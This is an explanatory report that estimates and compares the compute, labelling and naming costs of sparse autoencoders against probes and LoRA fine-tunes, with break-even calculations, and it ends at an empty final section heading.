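# Counting the training cost of sparse autoencoders in comparisons with probes and fine-tunes

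## Sparse autoencoders, task-specific baselines and the meaning of amortized cost

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs on language models to find directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a city or a hostile tone. One SAE can serve many tasks on the same model, whereas the usual alternatives, probes and fine-tunes, have to be trained separately for each task. Because an SAE takes much more compute to train than a probe, its value depends partly on how many tasks use it.

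A team that runs one language model in a product may want to detect several properties of its conversations, such as harassment, threats of violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and probably others that nobody has thought of yet. The team can train a separate classifier for each property, or it can train one SAE and search its features for a match to each property as the need arises.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

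A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, for every token at every layer. These lists are the model's activations, and researchers treat each one as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, describes the usual explanation, which is called the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network gives each concept its own direction in the space, and it can represent more concepts than there are dimensions as long as only a few are active at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

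Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the basic design. An encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds an offset and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function):

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE with its own direction and its own activation value. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its value, to produce an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

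x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. The number of latents is the SAE's width, which is normally much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and they mention a 34-million-latent SAE from another group.

Training needs no labels. Researchers run the language model over ordinary text, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

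‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' values, so it favours codes in which most latents are zero. The penalty is needed because, with more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same vector, and most of them are meaningless. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training gives up for sparsity.

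L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. With the penalty above, researchers can control L0 only indirectly, by trying different values of λ. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so k fixes L0 directly. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained a TopK SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4o with about 512,000 latents, of which 64, or about one in 8,000, could be active on any token.

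The latents in a newly trained dictionary have no labels. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers typically show another language model the passages that activate it most and ask for a short description. These descriptions are useful but not always right.

### The task-specific baselines

A linear probe is a small classifier that works directly on the activations. For the harassment detector, the team would collect conversations, label each one as harassing or harmless, record the model's activations on them, and fit one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Logistic regression is the standard way to fit the weights.

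A difference-in-means vector is even simpler. The team averages the activations over the harassing conversations and subtracts the average over the harmless ones. The result is a direction, and a new conversation scores high if its activations point that way.

Directions can also be used to steer a model, changing what it writes by adding to its activations along a chosen direction, or fixing their value along it, during generation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering, uses the additive form h + αw, where h is the activation, w the direction and α the steering strength. The direction may come from a difference in means, a probe or an SAE's decoder, so one dictionary can compete with quite different baselines.

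Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. The result, called a fine-tune, is a version of the model adapted to one purpose. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of much smaller matrices, whose product it adds to those weights.

Prompting requires no training. The team describes the property in words and asks the model whether a passage contains it or, for steering, puts an instruction before the user's request. This adds computation to every use, because the model has to process the extra text. Tillman and Mossing point out that a probe avoids this, since it can use activations the model already computed while producing its answer.

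Most of these studies compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harassing conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure is convenient because nobody needs to decide beforehand how high a score should raise an alarm.

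### Building a probe from latents

An SAE does not detect harassment by itself. The usual way to turn it into a detector is an SAE probe, a probe that takes latents as its inputs in place of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give a recipe that the team could follow step by step:

1. Run the model on every labelled conversation and keep the activation vector at the last token.
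2. Pass each vector through the SAE's encoder, which gives one value per latent.
3. For each latent, compute its average value on the harassing conversations and on the harmless ones, and take the size of the gap.
4. Keep the k latents with the widest gaps. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 when they wanted a probe that a person could read and 128 when they wanted accuracy.
5. Fit a logistic regression on those k values.

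Others vary the details. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each latent and kept the best one. Tillman and Mossing took each latent's highest value across the tokens of a passage, so that a signal in the middle of a conversation still counts, and found that about 1,000 latents worked well. In one of their two SAE variants, Wu and colleagues chose the latent with the highest AUROC on the training examples.

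All of these procedures use labelled examples, even though training the dictionary uses none. The team could skip the labels by searching the latents' written descriptions for "harassment" and trusting the match, but the descriptions are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

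The dictionary gives a team that has labels a better starting point. If a few latents already track the property, a classifier has less to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help most where labelled examples are few, unbalanced or partly wrong. A dictionary can also contain properties that nobody had in mind when it was trained, an advantage that supervised methods lack. Wu and colleagues built supervised dictionaries, in which each direction comes from labelled examples of one concept. They acknowledge that someone has to name each concept first, though adding another later does not require retraining the rest.

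### Amortized cost

An SAE needs a large amount of compute before its first use but no labels, while a probe needs labels and a little compute for each new property. Tillman and Mossing frame their experiments in much the same way, asking which method to use when labelled data, training compute or inference compute is scarce.

Accountants handle a one-off expense by spreading it over the things it helps to produce. Write F for the up-front cost, everything that the team spends on the dictionary before its first use, c for the cost of one further task after that, and n for the number of tasks. The amortized cost per task is

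F / n + c

Suppose that a dictionary costs 1,000 units and each detector built on it costs 1 unit more, while a linear probe costs nothing up front and 11 units per detector, most of it for labelling. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

| Detectors built | SAE, cost per detector | Linear probe, cost per detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 1 + 1 = 1,001 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,000 / 100 + 1 = 11 | 11 |
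| 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 + 1 = 2 | 11 |

The break-even number, n*, is 100. Below it the team should train probes, and above it the dictionary is cheaper.

The example assumes that the detectors are equally good and that a detector built on the dictionary costs less than a probe. The second assumption is far from obvious. If the team has to label as many conversations for an SAE probe as for an ordinary one, c is about the same for both, and no number of tasks will recover the 1,000 units. The dictionary would then be worth its cost only if it produced better detectors.

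### Amortized inference is something else

In work on sparse autoencoders, "amortized" also has a second sense, which concerns the encoder and is unrelated to the number of tasks.

It comes from the comparison with sparse coding, an older method that has a dictionary W but no encoder. Given an activation vector y, sparse coding looks for the code h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

and it begins the search afresh for every new vector. Algorithms such as ISTA and FISTA carry out the search in many small corrections, setting minor entries to zero as they go. As *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains in its background section, an SAE replaces this inner loop with a single pass through a trained encoder. Statisticians call such a shortcut amortized inference: one encoder, trained once, stands in for a separate optimisation on each input.

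The shortcut reduces accuracy. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder of the usual form, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, cannot recover every sparse code, even when an exact solution exists and a slower algorithm would find it. The linear map starts from a vector with relatively few dimensions, so its outputs cannot span the much larger space in which the true codes lie, and the nonlinearity cannot correct this. The resulting shortfall is called the "amortisation gap".

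In two papers, the "price" or "cost" of amortization means accuracy lost in exchange for speed, not the cost of training a dictionary. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) examines defects in the latents, including feature splitting, where one concept breaks up into several narrower latents, and feature absorption, where a general latent doesn't activate on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses "amortization cost" in the same sense.

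*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes on codes computed by a separate optimisation for each input, instead of by an encoder. These codes did better than TopK SAE codes on all eight of the paper's Gemma-2-2B datasets. A team that adopted the method would have to run an optimisation on every activation it monitors, but would get better detectors if the result holds up. The encoder is probably not the main problem with SAEs, though. In the paper's controlled experiments, replacing the encoder with an iterative solver while keeping the SAE's dictionary did not close the gap, because the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong.

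### Why the question arose in 2025

For the first year and a half of enthusiasm about SAEs, researchers mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed activations, and few studies compared them with standard methods on a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues make this complaint in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post to their probing study.

That changed in early 2025, when Wu and colleagues found SAEs uncompetitive at both detection and steering. Five supervised methods beat SAEs at detection, and Wu and colleagues described them as "much cheaper to train". Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and their team made fundamental SAE research a lower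 priority. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the case against SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*, where SAEs came close to LoRA on the *AxBench* steering test once a supervised procedure selected and labeled the latents. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point to a growing number of negative results, and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data where those features were known.

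The cost of training the dictionary hardly enters into the two large comparisons, because both used SAEs that others had already trained. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections of SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Wu and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, and they explain that they preferred models with existing SAEs in order to keep training costs down. For both groups, F was close to zero. Tillman and Mossing trained their own dictionary, on 136 billion tokens of text and a further 7.7 billion tokens of conversation. They were nevertheless more favourable to SAEs, recommending SAE-based probes over raw-activation probes where compute at the time of use is limited. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues expected dictionaries to be relatively expensive, but they could not say how the cost compares with that of the model under study, because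 nobody had publicly tried to cover every part of a model with dictionaries.

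## What each method costs to train and to use

Before anyone can use an SAE, its makers must run the language model over a large body of text, record the activations and fit a dictionary to them. They usually repeat the fitting at several layers, widths and sparsity levels, because nobody knows in advance which settings will work, and some runs fail. Another language model must also label the latents before people can search them by description. The up-front cost F includes all of these steps.

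### What goes into the up-front cost

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reports that SAEs are typically trained on 250 million to 5 billion tokens, all of which the language model has to process. Stopping the run at the layer of interest reduces this computation, by half for a layer in the middle of the model. Several SAEs can also train on the same activations, as in Karvonen's example, where six SAEs share one collection run.

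Sharing activations between training runs generally means storing them, which takes a lot of disk space. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the activations for 8 billion tokens, at a single point in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, filled about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). Lieberum and colleagues stored them because they wanted to be able to retrain SAEs at will, and because they calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. A team that knows its exact settings beforehand can generate activations during training without storing them.

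Most teams don't know beforehand which layers and sparsity settings they will need, so they train a grid of SAEs. A typical setup in *DLM-Scope* (2026) has 36 SAEs per model, with six sparsity settings at each of six layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) notes that if every layer gets its own SAE, training compute grows in proportion to the model's depth.

Published compute budgets often leave out failed runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200 GPUs, much of it for training transcoders (relatives of SAEs that learn to predict a sublayer's output from its input), but this excludes exploratory runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives a fuller account. Four SAEs took about 12 hours each to train on one H100 GPU. Evaluating them and 12 smaller ones at many stages of training took 500 to 650 hours, and the whole project probably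 used two or three times the listed total. That study was about evaluation, so a team that only wants a dictionary would need less compute for evaluation, but it would still have to test its SAEs to choose one.

### One dictionary in floating-point operations

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The example used here is a Gemma Scope SAE trained on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which have 3,584 dimensions. The SAE has a width of 131,072, and Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of this width on 8 billion tokens. The estimates below are original calculations from published settings, not reported measurements.

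1. Collecting the activations. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a rule that *PULSE* (2026) also uses. Layer numbers start at zero, so the model has to compute 21 of its 42 layers, which hold about 4.2 billion parameters. The cost is 2 × 4.2 billion × 8 billion, or 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.
2. Fitting the dictionary. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, the convention that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. The encoder and the decoder each have 3,584 × 131,072 weights. The cost is 6 × 2 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 8 billion, or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

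The total is 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. If five SAEs shared the activations, each would account for a fifth of the compute used to collect them, and the total per SAE would fall to about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The factor of 12 in the second step may be a little high. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) counts 10 for a linear autoencoder, because training doesn't need a gradient for the input data. Lieberum and colleagues seem to have counted 12. They report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds at 50.8% of peak speed. That is about 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, close to the formula's 2.3 × 10¹³. At that speed, training this SAE takes about a day.

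If an H100 GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about 40% of its peak, and rents for $2 an hour, training the dictionary takes 78 hours and costs about $155.

Much smaller dictionaries are also useful for research. Six SAEs of width 16,384, trained at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B on 200 million tokens, are enough to try out a new SAE design. The formulas give 10¹⁸ FLOPs for all six, or 40 minutes on the same GPU, which costs about $1. Real training is somewhat less efficient. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with about 500 million tokens per run, took 17 hours on two A800 GPUs. Scaled down to six SAEs and 200 million tokens, that is nearly three GPU-hours, so a few dollars may be more realistic.

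### A probe, an SAE probe and a LoRA fine-tune

Now suppose the team wants a harassment probe at the same layer and has 1,024 labelled prompts of at most 1,024 tokens each. The model has to process up to 1.05 million tokens, which takes 8.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Fitting a logistic regression to the 1,024 resulting vectors takes only about 10⁹ FLOPs, even with a hundred passes over the data. Running the model therefore accounts for almost all of the probe's compute, which costs about one cent on the assumed GPU. The dictionary costs as much as nearly 13,000 of these probes.

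An SAE probe needs the same model run as an ordinary probe, plus an encoder pass. Encoding one vector takes 2 × 3,584 × 131,072 operations, or 9.4 × 10⁸. This adds a negligible amount of compute if the team encodes only the last token of each prompt, and about 11% if it encodes every token. An SAE probe therefore never takes less compute than an ordinary probe on the same examples. It can reduce the per-task cost c only by needing fewer examples, which would reduce both the labelling and the model run.

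The AxBench settings used by Wu and colleagues are a realistic example of a fine-tune. They attached LoRA matrices at four layers of Gemma 2 9B and trained for 24 passes over the data. Of the 144 examples per concept, they used only the 72 positive ones, whose responses express the concept. An instruction and response together average about 119 tokens, so training covers about 206,000 tokens. At 6 operations per token for each of the model's 9.2 billion parameters, training takes 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. This is an upper estimate because LoRA needs no gradients for the frozen weights. Counting 4 operations instead of 6 gives 7.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

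| Gemma 2 9B, calculated from published settings | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| One SAE, layer 20, width 131,072, 8 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Linear probe, 1,024 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 8.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| SAE probe on the same prompts, every token encoded | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Linear probe, 144 AxBench examples | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| LoRA fine-tune, 72 AxBench examples, 24 passes | 0.8 to 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The fine-tune appears to need as little compute as a probe only because the first probe in the table reads so much text. On AxBench's short examples, training LoRA takes 50 to 80 times as much compute as training a probe, although both take very little compared with training the sparse autoencoder. Full fine-tuning is more demanding. Wu and colleagues had limited resources, so they tried it on only 20 of their 500 concepts, and only on the smaller model. It also requires storing a complete copy of the model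 for every task.

A fair count should also include the baselines' trial runs. Wu and colleagues tuned each method on ten concepts before the main experiment. For LoRA on the 9B model, they list two batch sizes, five learning rates and three training lengths. If they tried every combination on all ten concepts, they did 300 extra runs, many shorter than the final ones. Spread over 500 concepts, that adds less than one run per concept.

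### The cost of each use

A linear probe adds about 7,000 operations per token to the model's roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁰. A full encoder pass through the 131,072-latent dictionary adds 9.4 × 10⁸ per token, or 5% of the model's compute. Prompting the model to judge a 500-token conversation in a separate call takes at least 9 × 10¹² operations, more than two million times as many as the probe adds for the same conversation.

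The 5% is often avoidable. Gemma Scope's SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero if it falls below that latent's own threshold. A detector that relies on one latent can therefore skip the other 131,071 and use as little compute as a linear probe. Wu and colleagues used the SAEs this way, but they note that it does not work with TopK SAEs, which must compute every latent to find the k largest. TopK SAEs therefore need a full encoder pass, though every detector at that layer can share it.

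Steering with an SAE takes the same compute to run as steering with a difference in means, because both methods add a single vector to the activations.

### The price of names and labels

What a description costs depends on how much text the describing model reads and writes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the formula, in which P stands for the price of a token and T for the number of tokens:

cost per latent = P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out

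In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published prices for naming latents. With prompts averaging 963 tokens and replies averaging 30, naming a million latents cost $160 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and $3,400 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, naming the 131,072 latents in the worked example would cost $21 or $446, compared with about $155 for the training. EleutherAI also estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline running on Llama 3.1.

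Scoring the descriptions of latents can cost more than generating them. With GPT-4o mini, EleutherAI's cheapest scoring method cost $125 per million latents for every five test passages, and a useful score needs more than five. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing 540 latents with GPT-4.1 cost about $5 and scoring the descriptions cost $45.

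A one-shot description of a latent can often be improved. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests each candidate description on 24 new prompts and revises it for up to four rounds. The revised description beat the original for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, and for about 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet. Naming a dictionary's latents this carefully will therefore cost more than the 2024 prices. But a team that picks its latents with labelled examples, as in the SAE-probe recipe, doesn't need to name them and can leave that cost out of F.

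The corresponding expense for a probe is labels, which can be extremely cheap. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write their positive examples and put the price at under $0.00006 per example, or less than one cent for a concept with 144 examples. The true cost is probably about half that, because the concepts share their negative examples. The training set for 500 concepts has 36,216 examples, with 72 for each concept plus a common pool of 216.

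Wu and colleagues also built a training set of 1.15 million examples covering 16,000 concepts, the number of latents in a small SAE. At the same price per example, it cost at most $69. Naming 16,000 latents at EleutherAI's rates would cost between $3 and $54. The cost of supervision is therefore in the same range as that of making an unsupervised dictionary searchable.

Synthetic examples favour the probe most. But a team that wants to catch harassment in real conversations may need to pay people to label them. At an assumed 10 cents per conversation, 144 labels cost $14.40, well over a thousand times the AxBench price. Even at that price, the labels for 11 probes would cost about as much as the compute for one dictionary.

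### Whole suites

Gemma Scope shows how much compute and storage it can take to train SAEs across a whole model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three points in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

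Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. That percentage does not include the compute used to run the larger model whose outputs Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. The 15% figure is consistent with the figure of 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so at 6 operations per parameter per token its training took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²².

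The fitting formula gives nearly the same total, about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, when applied to every combination of model, layer and width in the release, with five sparsity levels for each. Running the three models to collect the activations adds only about 1%, because many SAEs share each run. In the single-dictionary example, collection took more than half of the compute.

Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest SAEs, with about a million latents each, at only six places, three in each of the two smaller models. They trained these on 16 billion tokens instead of 4 or 8 billion, and by the same formula, these SAEs account for about 30% of the total compute. At the assumed GPU price, the whole suite would cost around $90,000, not counting storage, failed runs or salaries.

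Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced in December 2025, covers all sizes of the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. The announcement does not include a figure for compute.

Part of the increase comes from models that span several layers. In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the compute for such a model would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, since its decoder connects every pair of layers. They reduced the growth to roughly linear with code that exploits the sparsity of the latents, and they started these models from trained single-layer SAEs to shorten training. They still describe a comprehensive suite as costly compared with probing or steering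 vectors.

### Growth with the size of the model

Training the Gemma Scope dictionaries took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. This is one answer to the question that Sharkey and colleagues left open, but it covers only one family of models and one choice of widths. Nobody knows whether the share would rise or fall for a much larger model.

A rough calculation suggests that the compute used to train SAEs could stay a roughly constant share of the compute used to train the model, if SAE width keeps pace with the model's number of dimensions and SAE training tokens keep pace with the model's own. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, sets the width at 16 times the number of dimensions for every dense model (one that uses all its parameters on each token). Fitting one SAE at every layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.2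 times as many operations per token as training that model does. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the ratio is 2.0. Training a suite of SAEs takes less compute than training the model only because SAEs train on so few tokens, at most 16 billion in Gemma Scope, against 8 trillion for Gemma 2 9B.

Measured training times are too erratic to test this. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, training 30 SAEs took 17 hours on Gemma 2 2B and 60 hours on Gemma 2 9B, which matches the ratio of the models' sizes. But training 30 SAEs on Qwen 2.5 3B, which is only slightly larger than Gemma 2 2B, took 37 hours. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training one SAE took 116 hours of A100 GPU time on Qwen3-1.7B but 352 hours on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, even though both SAEs used the same text and the same ratio of latents to dimensions.

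It is harder to know how many latents a dictionary needs for a large model. A width of 16 times the number of dimensions is a convention, and the number of concepts in a model may not grow in proportion to its dimensions. If it grows faster, a dictionary of conventional width will miss a growing share of the concepts. Keeping that share from growing would require wider dictionaries, probably trained on more tokens, and the compute needed to train them would rise faster than the compute needed to train the model.

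## When reuse repays the up-front cost, and who should be charged for it

At the prices assumed so far, a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B costs about $155 and a harassment probe at the same layer costs about one cent. The team's choice depends on how many more detectors it expects to build and how much the dictionary would raise or lower the cost of each one. It also depends on whether the team has to pay the $155, since Google DeepMind has already trained dictionaries for this model and gives them away.

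### The break-even number

Suppose that the team builds n detectors, and that an SAE and the baseline would do the job equally well. With the SAE it spends F + n × c_SAE in total, and with the baseline it spends n × c_baseline. The two totals are equal when

n* = F / (c_baseline − c_SAE)

The break-even number of tasks is the SAE's up-front cost divided by what it saves per task compared with the baseline. If an SAE costs $155 up front and saves $2 per task, it pays for itself at the 78th task. If it saves nothing per task, it never pays for itself, and if it costs more per task than the baseline, the team's total loss grows with each detector it builds.

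The per-task cost c must include running a detector as well as setting it up. If a detector needs a full encoder pass on every token, encoding about 120 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the dictionary. A detector that reads a single JumpReLU latent avoids almost all of the encoding compute.

Staff time also belongs in c, and it can easily far exceed the compute cost. At an assumed wage of $80 an hour, one minute of work costs $1.33, more than 80 times the compute cost of a LoRA fine-tune in the AxBench setting. An SAE latent that needs no training is therefore cheaper than a fine-tune only if finding and checking the latent takes no more staff time than setting up and checking the fine-tune.

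### When the results differ in quality

Two methods rarely turn out to be equally good, so the calculation needs a term for quality. Let g be the gain in value per task, meaning what the SAE's result is worth minus what the baseline's result is worth, in dollars. Let d be the extra cost per task, c_SAE − c_baseline, which is negative if the SAE is cheaper. The SAE pays if

n × (g − d) > F

When g = 0, this reduces to the break-even formula above. The signs of g and d give four combinations, shown here with invented dollar values and a $155 dictionary.

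| SAE compared with the baseline | g | d | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper per task | +$2 | −$1 | 52 |
| Better but dearer per task | +$2 | +$1 | 155 |
| Worse but cheaper per task | −$1 | −$3 | 78 |
| Worse and dearer per task | −$1 | +$1 | none |

An SAE that gives better results than the alternative and is cheaper per task will always repay its training cost if it is reused enough. If it is better but more expensive per task, or worse but cheaper, it can repay that cost only if the gain per task is larger than the loss. For example, an SAE whose better results are worth $2 more per task but which costs $3 more per task would never repay it.

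An SAE that performs worse than the alternative and is no cheaper to use on each task is never worth using, even if it is free to obtain (F = 0), because g − d is negative and each additional task adds to the loss. For example, in their harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues trained SAE probes and linear probes on the same 4,046 examples, and the SAE probes did worse on new kinds of prompt, regardless of what the dictionary cost.

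Putting a dollar value on g takes some guesswork. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harassing conversations a month, catching one is worth $5, and one detector catches one percentage point more of them than another at the same false-alarm rate. The better detector is worth an extra $50 a month, which adds up to more than the price of the dictionary within four months. Small differences in quality can therefore outweigh the cost of a single dictionary, whichever method they favor, and F matters most when the two methods are close in quality.

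The gain also varies between tasks. Smith and colleagues care about how often SAEs help and how large the benefit is, and they give some tasks much more weight than others. One success might be a cherry-picked case, and one failure might come from a task that suits SAEs badly. A fairer test replaces n × (g − d) with a sum over all the tasks that the team expects to have. Since owning a dictionary doesn't oblige anyone to use it, the sum needs to include only the tasks where the SAE comes out ahead:

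Σ max(0, gᵢ − dᵢ) > F

If an SAE wins on 5 tasks out of 100, by $10 each, the total gain is $50, which is less than the $155 it has to repay. This calculation slightly favors the SAE because it leaves out the cost of trying both methods on each task to learn which one wins.

What counts as a task matters too. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. If so, g would be negative for many detectors and positive for exploratory work, and an average over both would not describe either kind of work. Exploratory work also has baselines that take little compute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* considers how to explain why some headlines attract more readers than others. One existing approach, which needs no dictionary,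 is to show a language model examples of both kinds and ask it which concepts make the difference.

An SAE can improve the score of the baseline it is compared with. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and similar flaws from the data before training any probes, which helped the linear probes as well as the SAE probes. They acknowledge that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", though they think they could probably have found the flaws by other means given more time. If they are right, g for this kind of work is the value of the time the SAE saved.

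### Three worked cases

The following calculations are original to this report. They use the compute estimates for Gemma 2 and the assumptions that a GPU costs $2 an hour and that both methods give equally good results.

The first comparison is between an SAE probe and a linear probe trained on the same labelled prompts. The SAE probe needs the same run of the model plus an encoder pass, so it saves no compute over the linear probe, and no amount of reuse can make up for the compute used to train the SAE.

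An SAE probe could still save money if it reached the same accuracy with fewer labels. Suppose it needs 72 fewer labels per task. If people do the labelling at 10 cents per label, the saving is $7.20 per task, which covers the dictionary's cost after 22 tasks. If a language model writes the examples at the AxBench price of $0.00006 each, the saving is 0.4 cents per task, and breaking even takes about 36,000 tasks.

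Next, suppose that the team wants to steer the model and can either pick a latent by its description, with no training, or train a LoRA fine-tune for each concept. Each fine-tune costs 1.1 to 1.6 cents in compute, so the SAE breaks even at roughly 10,000 to 15,000 concepts, or 5,000 to 8,000 if five SAEs share one set of activations. But the latents must first be described, and describing all 131,072 costs between $21 and $446. With that included, an SAE that doesn't share activations breaks even somewhere between 11,000 and 57,000 concepts.

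Reuse repays the training cost more easily for the small research dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. By the formulas, training six of them costs about $1 in total. Buying labels for a probe instead costs just under 0.9 cents per concept, with 144 generated examples each. The dictionaries would pay for themselves after about 120 concepts, or several hundred if training actually costs a few dollars.

That break-even number again leaves out the cost of naming the latents. For one dictionary of 16,384 latents, naming adds between $3 and $56 at the per-latent prices quoted earlier. It might add more, since EleutherAI later put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $8,500, which is $93 for 16,384. With naming included, the break-even number rises to between 420 and 11,000 concepts. The team can skip naming if it uses labelled examples to choose latents, but then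 it has to buy the labels that the dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

| Comparison | F | Saving per task | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe against linear probe, same labels | $155 | none | none |
| Latent against LoRA fine-tune, without naming | $155 | 1.1–1.6 cents | 10,000–15,000 |
| Latent against LoRA fine-tune, with naming | $176–$601 | 1.1–1.6 cents | 11,000–57,000 |
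| Small dictionaries against generated labels, without naming | $1 | 0.9 cents | 120 |
| Small dictionary against generated labels, with naming | $4–$94 | 0.9 cents | 420–11,000 |
| Small dictionary against human labels, with naming | $4–$94 | $14.40 | 1–7 |

The price of a label affects these results more than the price of the dictionary does. When people do the labelling, even the $155 dictionary breaks even after 13 to 42 concepts, including the cost of naming. Real savings would probably be smaller, because descriptions of latents are sometimes wrong and a careful team would want some labelled examples to check them. Twenty examples would cost $2 per concept and reduce the saving to $12.40.

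All of these results assume that the latents are as good as what they replace and that one dictionary can supply enough useful concepts to reach the break-even number. The second assumption is far from certain when that number is in the thousands.

### Who should pay for the dictionary

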